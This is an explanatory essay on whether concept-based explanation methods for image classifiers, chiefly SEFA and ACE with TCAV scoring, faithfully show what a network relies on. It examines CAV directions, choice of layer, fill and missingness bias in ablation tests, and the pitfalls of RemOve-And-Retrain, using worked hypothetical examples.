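# Do concept-based explanations show what an image classifier relies on? SEFA, ACE and the tests of faithfulness

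## What does it mean for a network to rely on a concept?

A concept-based explanation describes what drives an image classifier's decisions in terms of things a person can name, such as long hair, stripes or a grey background. Its main use is to help the people who deploy a classifier check whether it is right for a poor reason, such as a feature that its training photographs happened to share.

Soilis (2020), in the TU Delft master's thesis *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*, applied two such methods to a network that classifies photographs of pedestrians as male or female. One was his own method, SEFA, and the other was Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. SEFA ranked hair length first for both classes, while ACE returned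 mostly grey and white surfaces, such as pavement and shirts. These results do not strictly contradict each other, since a classifier can use several things at once. But a person deciding whether to trust this classifier would draw very different conclusions from them, and it is not obvious what would make either result correct.

### The classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and outputs one number per class, called a logit. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The network computes the logits through a series of layers, each of which calculates a new set of numbers, its activations for that image, from those of the layer before. Training adjusts the weights in every layer until the predictions fit the labels on the training images. The labels give only the correct class, so they don't determine which part of a photograph the network learns to use.

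Soilis built his gender classifier from Inception-V3, a network already trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public image collection. He replaced its last layer with one that had two outputs and trained the network further on the new task, a process called fine-tuning. He let the weights change in all layers because holding the lower ones fixed gave worse accuracy. The new dataset held 49,302 crops from street surveillance footage, each 75 by 75 pixels and showing roughly the head and upper body. The finished classifier was right on 76.25% of its test images, so any explanation of it also has to account for many mistakes.

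A local explanation concerns one prediction. It is usually a saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels to which the prediction is most sensitive. A global explanation concerns a whole class, such as what makes a network answer "female". Collecting many local explanations doesn't readily produce a global one because, as Soilis points out, it isn't useful to learn that pixel 200 mattered in one photograph and not in the next. That pixel may fall on an ear in the first and on the road in the second. Concepts are meant to provide a vocabulary that applies across images, and both SEFA and ACE use them to explain classes.

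### Four claims about a concept

Soilis wants a global explanation to answer questions such as whether the model associates a bag with the female class and whether it uses black objects to classify someone as male. These two questions are listed together as if they were the same kind, but they need different evidence. People also easily confuse them with two other claims.

The weakest claim is that a concept is present in the images. Ghorbani and colleagues note that asphalt appears in almost every ImageNet photograph of a police van, yet ACE scored it as unimportant for that class.

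A concept is associated with a predicted class if the two occur together more often than chance. When ACE ranked players' jerseys above the ball for the class "basketball", Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. The network may use jerseys, but the count doesn't show whether it does, because the count would be the same if the network used only the ball.

Another claim is that the concept can be read from the network's activations. The standard tool for this is a probe, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines as a classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but it may be that no later layer uses it. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen probed untrained networks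 using generated images of coloured, textured shapes. From the final convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, the probe recovered the colour perfectly. The network had random weights and no task, so it could not have been relying on colour for anything.

Reliance is the strongest of the four claims. A classifier relies on a concept if changing only that concept changes its output, meaning either the predicted class or the logit. If the change shifts the logit but not the predicted class, the classifier still relies on the concept, but less.

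An image classifier does not always rely on the activations from which a concept is easiest to read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) tests this in a vision transformer fine-tuned to count black squares and rectangles on a grid. Such a network cuts the image into patches and keeps a vector of activations for each one. Huang and Chang trained probes to read the total count from a single patch's vector. They also ran the network on an image with two objects and on a copy with one object erased, moved a patch's vector from the first run into the second, and checked whether the answer changed from one to two. In the final layers, probes read the count from the patches that held objects with over 90% accuracy, yet transplanting those patches' vectors changed no predictions. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but transplanting their vectors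 did change the answer.

This experiment used one network, drawings of black shapes and 20 sets of images, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are in classifiers of photographs. It does show that information can be readable from a network without the network relying on it. It also shows that a patch can be important even when a probe performs poorly on it, though a transplant moves everything in the vector and so cannot show which piece of information caused the effect.

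Work on language models supports the same distinction. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the internal features that a probe weighted heavily with those that influenced the model's behaviour. Removing features that the probe and the model had in common flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that only the probe used and 1% for random features. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, say that after finding that a network represents something, researchers should remove or change it and check whether the later computation changes as expected.

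### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the classifier relies on, and plausible to the extent that it seems right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* about language processing, but their argument for distinguishing the two also applies to image classifiers. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge is worse off than with no explanation, because he now believes he knows what the prediction was based on.

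Plausibility is a poor guide to what a network relies on. Hair length is a plausible cue for a gender classifier and grey pavement is not, but the network could rely on either. Soilis calls some lower-ranked results intuitive because they tie a visible ear or neck to the male class, and long hair tends to cover both. This is a sensible observation about photographs of pedestrians, but it would be just as sensible if the network ignored ears altogether.

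Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject users' success at a task as a test. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

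An explanation leaves things out by design, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful one will probably never turn up, and they ask for a measure of degree. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, offer one for concept methods. It needs a surrogate, a simpler model that computes the classifier's output from the concepts alone. With $\Phi(X)$ for the classifier's output on image $X$, $E(X)$ for the explanation, $s$ for the surrogate and $d$ for some measure of difference, their general form is

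$$\text{Faith}(E; d, s) = \int d\big(\Phi(X),\, s(E(X))\big)\, dX$$

The measure is an error, so the best score is zero, which means the surrogate reproduces the classifier on every input. Kumar and Ahuja scored existing methods with their own version of this measure, and many methods whose output looked compelling scored badly. They also found that nearly every new concept method came with its own new measure of faithfulness, which made the published scores hard to compare.

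### Two cues that go together

In a made-up example, a classifier uses only hair length to label people in photographs, calling those with long hair "female" and those with short hair "male". Half of the 1,000 photographs show people with long hair. The background is grey in 95% of these and in 5% of the others, so a grey background matches long hair 95% of the time.

| | Grey background | Other background |
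|---|---|---|
| Long hair, predicted female | 475 | 25 |
| Short hair, predicted male | 25 | 475 |

In SEFA, a person describes the areas that saliency maps highlight in a sample of photographs. SEFA then ranks the descriptions by how strongly they go with the predicted class, using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. In this example, V between grey background and the prediction is 0.90 (with two equal halves, it is 0.95 minus 0.05). The highest value Soilis reports for the gender classifier in his comparison with ACE is 0.58. Despite this strong association, the classifier here does not rely on the background at all. Changing only the background in every photograph changes no predictions, while changing only the hair changes all 1,000.

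Hair itself has a V of 1, so a ranking would still put it first if the record of who has long hair were perfect. But if annotators get hair wrong in one photograph out of ten, in both directions equally, its V falls to 0.80, and the background ranks above it. Probe accuracy can also mislead, because a probe trained to detect grey backgrounds could reach 95% accuracy even if the activations held nothing but hair length. Similarly, a surrogate that predicts "female" whenever the background is grey would agree with the classifier on 950 of the 1,000 photographs. That looks like high faithfulness, but the surrogate would be right only half the time on photographs where hair and background vary independently.

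The 50 photographs in which the cues disagree show that the network relies on the background. If there were none, counting would not help, and one would have to make such images.

Reliance is harder to define when either of two cues is enough to produce a prediction. Suppose the classifier predicted "female" whenever a photograph had long hair or a grey background. On the 475 photographs with both, changing one cue alone would not change the prediction, so a local explanation based on single changes would give neither cue any importance. Across all 1,000 photographs, however, each change would alter 500 predictions. It is therefore safer to conclude that a change has no effect on a class than on a single image, and safer still after also changing the cues together.

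Real networks often use both cues. Waterbirds, a test dataset from 2019, consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a standard network on it. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 73.8%, compared with 91.9% for a network trained on backgrounds that carried no information about the type of bird. The standard network therefore relied on the background. But it reached 93.7% when the birds were shown on plain grey, so it had also learned the birds almost as well as it could have. They also found that its logits were close to a sum of two parts, one from the bird and one from the background. "Bird" and "background" are both faithful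 answers for a network like that, and it is more useful to ask how much each contributes.

A network also may not use every cue that predicts the label. When shape and colour predicted the label equally well, Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour almost perfectly from the trained network, but shape much less accurately.

### No answer key

In the made-up case, we started with the rule, so we could check an explanation against it. We have no such rule for an ordinary trained network. Soilis notes that nobody knows exactly which image features his model uses, which makes it hard to judge whether a method has returned the right ones. We can inspect all the weights, but they aren't labelled with concepts such as "hair". The labels on the photographs show whether a prediction is correct, but not how the network reached it. If we asked people to supply the correct explanations, we would again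 be judging explanations by their plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg warn.

Researchers have tried three ways around this, and all three appear in the thesis. The most direct is ablation, which means removing a concept from the image or the activations and seeing what changes. This closely follows the definition of reliance. But a photograph with a grey patch pasted over the hair is also off-distribution, or unlike anything in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. Kumar and Ahuja think this problem is serious enough to avoid deletion tests altogether.

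Another way is to plant a cue in the training data. Soilis fine-tuned a second gender classifier on men photographed from the front and women photographed from behind, then checked whether SEFA's results reflected the difference in viewpoint. This comes closest to having a known correct answer, but that answer is for a different network from the one that needed explaining, and it assumes that the fine-tuned network learned to use the cue.

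The last is agreement between methods. In Soilis's experiments, SEFA and ACE returned some of the same features, and he took the overlap as a sign that those features matter to the model. This inference is reasonable if the methods fail in different ways. But two methods that both respond to association would wrongly agree on the grey background in the example above.

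## How does ACE explain a classifier?

ACE starts with a trained classifier and some images of one class. It returns groups of image fragments, such as pieces of tyre or asphalt, and scores each group's importance to the class using an older method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). With TCAV alone, a person has to think of a concept and collect pictures of it before testing it. Ghorbani and colleagues automated the search because a classifier may rely on concepts that few people would think to test, such as pavement in a gender classifier.

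### From photographs to clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes, using 50 training images for each. Their classifier was Inception-V3, the network that Soilis later fine-tuned. They cut up each image three times with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. They aimed for 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the large segments could capture objects and the small ones textures and colours. These targets add up to 145 overlapping segments per image, or 7,250 per class.

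Each segment then goes through the network on its own. Inception-V3 takes inputs of a fixed size, so ACE stretches the segment to that size, ignoring its proportions, and fills any area the segment doesn't cover with mid-grey, which becomes zero in the network's input. ACE records the activations in a late layer, mixed_8, and treats two segments as similar if their activations are close. It then sorts the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups.

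ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre and discards clusters that are rare in the class. With 50 images, it keeps a cluster that has segments from more than 25 images, more than 50 segments from at least 13 images, or more than 100 segments. At most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments (14%) remain.

These rules remove incidental details, such as the grass in a single photograph of a police van, but they also remove rare cues. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) trained skin-cancer classifiers on photographs in which 1% of the melanoma images carried a printed timestamp, to encourage the networks to use it. A random sample of 50 melanoma images would contain no timestamp about 60% of the time, and would rarely contain more than two. ACE would almost certainly miss this cue, even if a network relied on it heavily.

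### Scoring a cluster with TCAV

If a layer has $m$ activations, each image is a point in a space of $m$ dimensions. TCAV trains a linear classifier to find a flat boundary between the points for the concept's examples and the points for random images. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary that points to the concept's side. ACE uses the surviving segments of a cluster as the concept's examples.

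The next step is to find out how the logit of a class would respond if an image's activations moved a tiny distance along the CAV. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ in layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network up to the logit of class $k$, and $v$ for the CAV. Kim and colleagues compute the directional derivative

$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

A positive value means that a small step towards the concept would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the value is positive:

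$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$. These are whole photographs, even when the CAV comes from segments.

The derivative is better evidence of reliance than association or a probe's accuracy, because it is computed through the network's own later layers. But Ghorbani and colleagues call a concept important if the correct prediction needs it to be present, whereas the derivative measures the effect of adding slightly more of it. A photograph of a zebra may have so many stripes that a few more would leave the logit unchanged, although removing them all would change the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues also tested the effect of adding and removing whole concepts, which is closer to their definition.

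Any set of images, even a random one, produces a CAV. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a different set of random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to correct for multiple tests. In one layer of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, the concept "dotted" received a high score for zebras, and the test correctly rejected it.

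A concept can pass the test even if its effect is small. If the scores averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10 over 500 runs, the t-statistic would be about 4.5 and the concept would pass easily. The test also does not detect a fault that all the runs share, such as concept images that have something in common besides the concept.

### Only the sign counts

Suppose that TCAV tests three concepts on 100 photographs of women.

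| Concept | Derivative of the "female" logit | Average derivative | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.002 on all 100 images | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| B | +3 on all 100 images | 3 | 1.00 |
| C | +5 on 49 images, −0.01 on 51 images | 2.44 | 0.49 |

A small step along B's CAV moves the logit 1,500 times as far as the same step along A's, yet both score 1.00. C has a strong effect on nearly half the photographs and almost none on the others, but its score is just below the neutral value of 0.5. ACE ranks its clusters by these scores, so A would tie for first and C would come last.

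Kim and colleagues state that the score depends only on the sign, and they mention that one could use the size instead. Captum's *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for a library of explanation tools, describes both options. The jump at zero is also a lasting source of variance in the scores, according to Tiomoko, Samek and Jung (2026).

If every operation between a layer and the logit is linear, the gradient is the same for all images, so the derivative has the same sign for all of them. A single CAV then scores 0 or 1, unless the derivative is exactly zero, and any score in between must come from averaging over several CAVs. Ghorbani and colleagues used a layer with non-linear layers above it, which avoids this problem.

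### Logit or loss

In a classifier with two outputs, only the difference between the logits affects the prediction. TCAV, as Kim and colleagues define it, takes the derivative of one logit at a time. Suppose a step towards "grey pavement" raises both the "female" and the "male" logit by 0.5 per unit on every photograph. Its TCAV score would be 1.0 for both classes, even though the step changes no predictions. If the "female" logit rose by 0.8 and the "male" logit by 0.5, the step would shift predictions towards "female", but both scores would still be 1.0.

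The result is different if the derivative is of the training loss. For an image of class $k$, the usual loss is $-\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability that the network assigns to that class. With two classes, F and M, the derivatives of the log-probabilities along the CAV are

$$p_M\,(S_F - S_M) \quad \text{for F}, \qquad p_F\,(S_M - S_F) \quad \text{for M}$$

On any single image, these have opposite signs or are both zero. When the logits rise by 0.8 and 0.5, pavement now scores 1.0 for "female" and 0 for "male", which is correct.

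Even with the loss, a concept can score high for both classes, because TCAV computes each class's score on that class's own images. Sharper focus might push photographs of women towards "female" and photographs of men towards "male". High scores for both classes would then reflect a real effect on the network's classifications, whereas with separate logits they may only mean that the concept raises both outputs together.

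The published definition of TCAV uses the derivative of the class logit, but the published code seems to use the derivative of the loss. *Gradient of activation arrays*, a thread on the forum of the programming library PyTorch, quotes a function from Kim's code. According to a comment there, the gradient points in the direction that decreases the probability of the class, and the code accordingly counts negative products. This fits the gradient of a loss rather than a logit, so the code probably differentiates the loss. Xplique, a library of explanation methods, follows the paper and defines the derivative on the class logit. PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score* uses whatever output the user's network gives for the class. Two people could therefore run "TCAV" on the same gender classifier with the same images and get different rankings. A published score for a two-class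 network is hard to interpret unless its authors say which derivative they took.

### What stretching does to a segment

ACE enlarges a fragment of an image, such as a patch of pavement, to the size of a photograph and fills the gaps with grey. The result is off-distribution for any network trained on ordinary photographs. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues object in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that the stretching distorts shapes and discards scale, and that the fill colour may not be neutral. Ghorbani and colleagues say that resizing works fine in practice, but works best with classifiers that are robust to changes of scale and proportion.

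The loss of scale is sometimes useful, as when it let ACE group two car windows as one concept although one was twice as big as the other. But it is a serious handicap for a concept such as hair length, because short and long pieces of hair can look much the same after ACE has stretched both to the full input size. ACE could find a cluster of hair, but it has no good way to show that the hair is long. Ghorbani and colleagues also restrict their claims to concepts that consist of groups of pixels, and length is a property of such a group in relation to the rest of the picture. ACE's failure to name hair length, which SEFA did name, may therefore be due more to the limits of what ACE can express than to the classifier.

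The small size of Soilis's photographs makes this worse. With the settings that Ghorbani and colleagues used, the finest segmentation of a 75-by-75-pixel crop gives segments of roughly 8 by 8 pixels, and the coarsest gives segments of about 19 by 19. Patches this small show little except colour when enlarged, so one might expect the results to be mostly grey and white surfaces whatever the network relied on.

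The grey fill can also affect the CAV. If all the concept's examples contain fill and the random images are ordinary whole photographs, a linear classifier can separate the two groups partly by the fill. The derivative then mixes the network's responses to the concept and to blank grey areas. Repeating the training with new random photographs would not reveal the problem, because the concept's examples would still contain the fill. Cutting up and padding the random images in the same way would remove the difference.

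### Clusters that mix or repeat things

Ghorbani and colleagues tested their clusters on 30 people. Participants saw six images, five of them from one cluster, and found the odd one out 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. When asked to describe a cluster in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. These are good results, but they show only that the clusters are plausible to people, not that the network relies on them.

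Grobrügge and colleagues later got less favourable results. They showed 41 people a test image with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts from the same class it belonged to. With ACE's concepts, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and they called 46% of the concepts recognisable. The different task may explain much of the difference from the earlier results, because a cluster can look uniform and still be hard to tell from similar clusters. For example, Ghorbani and colleagues found that ACE had split the ocean into wavy, calm and shiny water, all with similarly high scores.

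They also admit that some clusters are incoherent, either because of errors in segmentation or clustering or because things that a network represents similarly may not look similar to people. However, they report that no incoherent cluster reached the top five in any of the 100 classes. This is reassuring about ImageNet classifiers, but less so about a fine-tuned one, because ACE's measure of similarity rests on earlier research with networks trained on large and varied datasets. Soilis let every layer change while training on only two classes, so his network may have stopped distinguishing between things when the difference didn't help it tell men from women. Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2024), in *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*, also fine-tuned Inception-V3 before applying ACE, but they were more cautious, freezing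 its first 52 convolutional layers and training it on 38 classes of leaf.

### Where the CAV points

Even with clean examples, a CAV can point in the wrong direction. The classifier that produces it is trained only to separate two groups of points, and the direction that separates them best is not always the direction of the concept.

A layer might have two activations. The first equals the photograph's brightness, plus 1 if the concept is present, and the second equals the brightness alone. Adding the concept changes the activations by $(1, 0)$, so this is the concept's true direction. But brightness varies between photographs, so the first activation alone doesn't reliably show whether the concept is present. The linear classifier can cancel the brightness by subtracting the second activation from the first, which leaves 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. Its CAV therefore points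 along $(1, -1)$, 45 degrees from the true direction.

Now let the logit be the first activation plus three times the second. Adding the concept raises the logit by 1, but a step of length one along the CAV changes the logit by $(1-3)/\sqrt{2}$, or about −1.4. The TCAV score is therefore 0 when it should be 1, even though the linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly.

Pahde and colleagues call a factor like brightness in this example a distractor. They correct for it with the pattern-based CAV. For a concept that is either present or absent, this is the average activation of the images with the concept minus the average activation of the images without it. If brightness in the example is spread equally over both groups, it cancels out, leaving $(1, 0)$.

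To test the remedy, they made pairs of images with and without a concept and took the difference in activations as the true direction. The concepts were timestamps on skin photographs, raised brightness in hand X-rays, and body parts of computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, the pattern-based CAV was closer to the true direction than the usual CAV on all three datasets. The usual CAV was better at separating the images, so a CAV's accuracy as a classifier is poor evidence that it points in the right direction.

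The remedy works only if the distractor is equally common in both groups. If most example photographs of long hair also have a grey background and the comparison photographs don't, the difference of averages contains both hair and background. ACE has less of this problem than TCAV applied to whole photographs, since a segment of pavement usually contains no hair. But if only the concept's examples contain grey fill, the fill would remain in the difference.

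Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, wanted a faster method and arrived at practically the same vector. FastCAV subtracts the average activation of all the images, concept and random together, from the average activation of the concept's images. The overall average lies on the line between the two group averages, so the result has the same direction as the pattern-based CAV. On Inception-V3, FastCAV took 0.4 seconds per CAV, and a trained linear classifier took 44.7 seconds. Across the networks they compared, FastCAV was 46 times as fast on average.

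Schmalwasser and colleagues also prove that FastCAV and the usual method give the same vector under certain conditions. One is that the activations in each group spread out equally in all directions. The brightness example breaks that condition, and Pahde and colleagues expect the usual CAV to go wrong in such cases. On Inception-V3, the two kinds of vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, or an angle of about 26 degrees. Schmalwasser and colleagues consider the vectors close enough to be interchangeable, and when they reran ACE on lionfish, both versions found stripes, with scores of 0.78 and 0.73. But a 26-degree difference can change the sign of a small derivative, and the TCAV score still depends only on those signs when FastCAV is used.

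### The choice of layer

A CAV belongs to one layer, and the same concept can score differently in another. Kim and colleagues found that "striped" influenced the zebra class in earlier layers, while the influence of a race concept on the class "ping-pong ball" grew in layers closer to the output. They regard scores near the output as a sign of more direct influence on the prediction. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that polka dots were the most important of three patterns for ladybirds in GoogLeNet's earlier layers. Stripes, which they suspect are blades of grass, also became important in the later layers.

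Someone who looked at only one of these layers could have missed the grass. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers and chose mixed_8 as the best compromise, because earlier layers are better for comparing textures and colours and later ones are better for comparing objects. That is a reason to cluster segments in mixed_8, but it doesn't show that a concept's score there represents its influence on the whole network. ACE could cluster in one layer and score in several others.

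### Replacing the segments and the score

Grobrügge and colleagues changed more of ACE in their 2025 method, HU-MCD. They segment images with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on outlines that people had drawn, so the segments tend to follow whole objects and recognisable parts. They pass a mask through the classifier along with the image and discard activations that depend only on hidden pixels, instead of filling the surroundings with grey. They begin masking after the first layer, because masking earlier would blur the edges of small segments. In their test, people matched highlighted regions to concepts correctly 70% of the time with HU-MCD.

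Better outlines make concepts easier to name, but they don't make the explanation more faithful. If a network relied on something without a clear outline, such as the overall tint of a photograph, segments that follow objects might hide it. The change of scoring bears more directly on faithfulness. HU-MCD represents each concept by a set of directions, a subspace, instead of a single vector. It splits the activations $\phi$ of the last hidden layer into a part $\phi_i$ for each concept and a remainder $\phi_\perp$ that no concept covers. With $w$ for the weights of a class and $b$ for a constant, the logit is

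$$z = \sum_i w \cdot \phi_i + w \cdot \phi_\perp + b$$

Each term has a size as well as a sign, so a weak concept no longer scores the same as a strong one. Subtracting a concept's contribution to the "male" logit from its contribution to the "female" logit also shows which class the concept favours and by how much. A large remainder indicates that the concepts leave out much of what the network computes, whereas ACE discards most of its segments without estimating how much is lost.

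But the terms would add up to the logit no matter how the activations were divided, so a correct sum doesn't show that a subspace represents the concept people see in its segments. The equation also holds only if all the operations after the layer are linear. For earlier layers, Grobrügge and colleagues suggest approximating the rest of the network with a linear model, but the contributions would then be only as accurate as that approximation.

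## Does changing the image show which concepts matter?

Pixel ablation tests whether a network relies on a concept by erasing the part of an image that shows the concept and running the network again. But the erased pixels have to be replaced with something, and the network responds to the replacement too.

### ACE's own test

Ghorbani and colleagues checked ACE's rankings on 1,000 ImageNet validation images from the 100 classes they had explained. They assigned every segment of each image to the concept whose examples it most resembled in the network's activations. They then removed the concepts one by one, starting with the highest TCAV score, and recorded the network's accuracy. In a second version, they added the concepts one by one.

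Removing the top five concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. Adding only the top five restored accuracy to about 80% of its original level. Ghorbani and colleagues also plotted the results for random and reversed orders, but gave no figures for either in the text. Those figures matter because removing any five concepts might do nearly as much damage. They also didn't say what replaced the missing parts of the images or how much of each image the top five concepts covered.

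Grobrügge and colleagues repeated both versions of the test in 2025 with a different network, ResNet-50, on 500 images from ten classes. They plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed, so a ranking couldn't score better just by putting the largest concepts first. When they added concepts to a fully masked image, ACE's ranking did about as well as a random one. They were promoting a rival method, HU-MCD, which beat ACE in both versions. But their comparison is fairer than the 2019 one, and it makes the 2019 result look less secure.

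Another of the 2019 experiments is harder to dismiss. Ghorbani and colleagues made 100 images per class by pasting examples of the class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 classes, and over 40% for more than half the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. A blank background could easily stop a network from recognising a zebra, but it could hardly make the network answer "zebra" for one set of fragments and "liner" for another. This safeguard mostly disappears with only two classes, because a background that pushed the network towards "female" on every image would make it classify all the images built from photographs of women correctly.

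### When the fill is evidence

A network can't treat a grey or black patch as missing, so it processes the patch as part of a picture that is now unlike its training images. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the effect by blacking out small squares in 10,000 ImageNet images. As they blacked out more squares, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first. With a quarter of the image blacked out, the predictions had little to do with what was still visible.

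Jain and colleagues then asked whether an ablation test could still identify a good explanation. They used LIME, which scores regions of an image by switching them off in many combinations. They blacked out random regions and the regions that LIME ranked highest for the ResNet itself, for a second ResNet trained from a different random start, and for a vision transformer. All four choices changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate. A test like this could not have shown that ACE's ranking was better than chance.

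The problem is worse when the fill resembles the concept under test. Suppose a made-up gender classifier computes the "female" logit minus the "male" logit as

$$d = 2h + 5g - 2$$

Here $h$ is 1 for long hair and 0 for short hair, and $g$ is the share of the photograph that is grey. The classifier predicts "female" if $d$ is above zero. Suppose someone tests the classifier by painting over parts of a photograph in mid-grey, the colour that ACE uses to pad its segments. In both photographs below, grey pavement covers 30% of the image. The man's blue coat covers 20% of his photograph, and the woman's long hair covers 20% of hers.

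| Photograph | Change | Grey share | $d$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, short hair | None | 0.30 | −0.5 | Male |
| Man, short hair | Grey over the coat | 0.50 | +0.5 | Female |
| Man, short hair | Grey over the pavement | 0.30 | −0.5 | Male |
| Woman, long hair | None | 0.30 | +1.5 | Female |
| Woman, long hair | Grey over the hair | 0.50 | +0.5 | Female |
| Woman, long hair | Haircut, same grey share | 0.30 | −0.5 | Male |

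The tester would get all three concepts wrong. The coat would seem important, although painting any other coloured area of that size grey would have the same effect. Grey would seem irrelevant because painting grey over grey changes nothing, but repainting the pavement green would lower $d$ from −0.5 to −2. Hair would seem unimportant because the fill adds enough evidence for "female" to keep the prediction the same.

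A similar effect occurs in a real medical classifier. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a vision transformer correctly labelling a brain scan "tumor". When they blacked out parts of the scan away from the tumour, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, such masking skewed the predictions towards "healthy", so the black patches acted as evidence for that class.

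There is a simple check for this. One masks random parts of many images and compares how often each class is predicted before and after. Following Jain and colleagues, Sridhar and colleagues measure the shift as

$$\sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

with $p_k$ for the share of masked images that the network assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ for the share of intact ones. If a gender classifier called half the intact photographs and 80% of the masked ones "female", the result would be about 0.19, using natural logarithms. A result of zero doesn't clear the fill completely, because it could still be changing equally many predictions in each direction.

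### Retraining after removal

The best-known response to this problem is to train a network on images that contain the fill. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) call their version RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It tests saliency methods, which rank pixels instead of concepts. In every training and test image, ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy counts in favour of the ranking.

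Hooker and colleagues first removed 90% of the pixels at random. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact ImageNet images to 0.5% on the altered ones. Networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered about 83% of the lost accuracy, which suggests that most of the loss came from the altered images being unlike the original training images rather than from missing information.

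They then tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets, training five networks for each setting. Three widely used saliency methods did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse, although all three had appeared to work when the networks were not retrained. Two methods that combine many noisy saliency maps did far better than random.

A smaller experiment on generated data, where the informative features were known, also supports retraining. Only four of the 16 features carried information about the label, and the experiment used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features had been removed.

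However, ROAR tests a newly trained network instead of the one that needed explaining. In the earlier example, the classifier uses only hair length, and the background matches hair length in 95% of the photographs. Suppose hair length also matches the labels perfectly. If the hair were removed, the original classifier would be guessing, but a new network trained on the photographs without hair could learn to use the background and reach 95% accuracy. ROAR would then make hair look almost unimportant, even though the original classifier relied on nothing else.

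Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated network is not the original one, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes another explanation method, is more cautious. It treats ROAR scores as a sign of whether a method finds the dataset's key features, and deletion without retraining as a measure of a particular network.

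Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that an explanation can get a better ROAR score while being less faithful to the network. In their example, each image has two pixels. The first is the label and the second is random noise. An explanation names one of the pixels, depending on what the network uses. Replacing it with a rule that always names the first pixel improves the ROAR score, even though the rule ignores the network. By the same reasoning, a faithful explanation of a bad network would score poorly. If the network used the noise, a faithful explanation would name the second pixel, and removing that pixel would not lower the retrained network's accuracy. This matters for a classifier like Soilis's, which made many mistakes. A faithful explanation would have to include whatever caused those mistakes, but including it would not improve the ROAR score.

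Song and colleagues also found that ROAR gives better scores to masks of a certain shape. They blurred saliency maps without using the network, so the blurring could not add any information about it. One kind of blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74, probably because blurring produces more compact masks, which remove whole structures. On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, accuracy after retraining was 71% when half the pixels were removed at random, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed.

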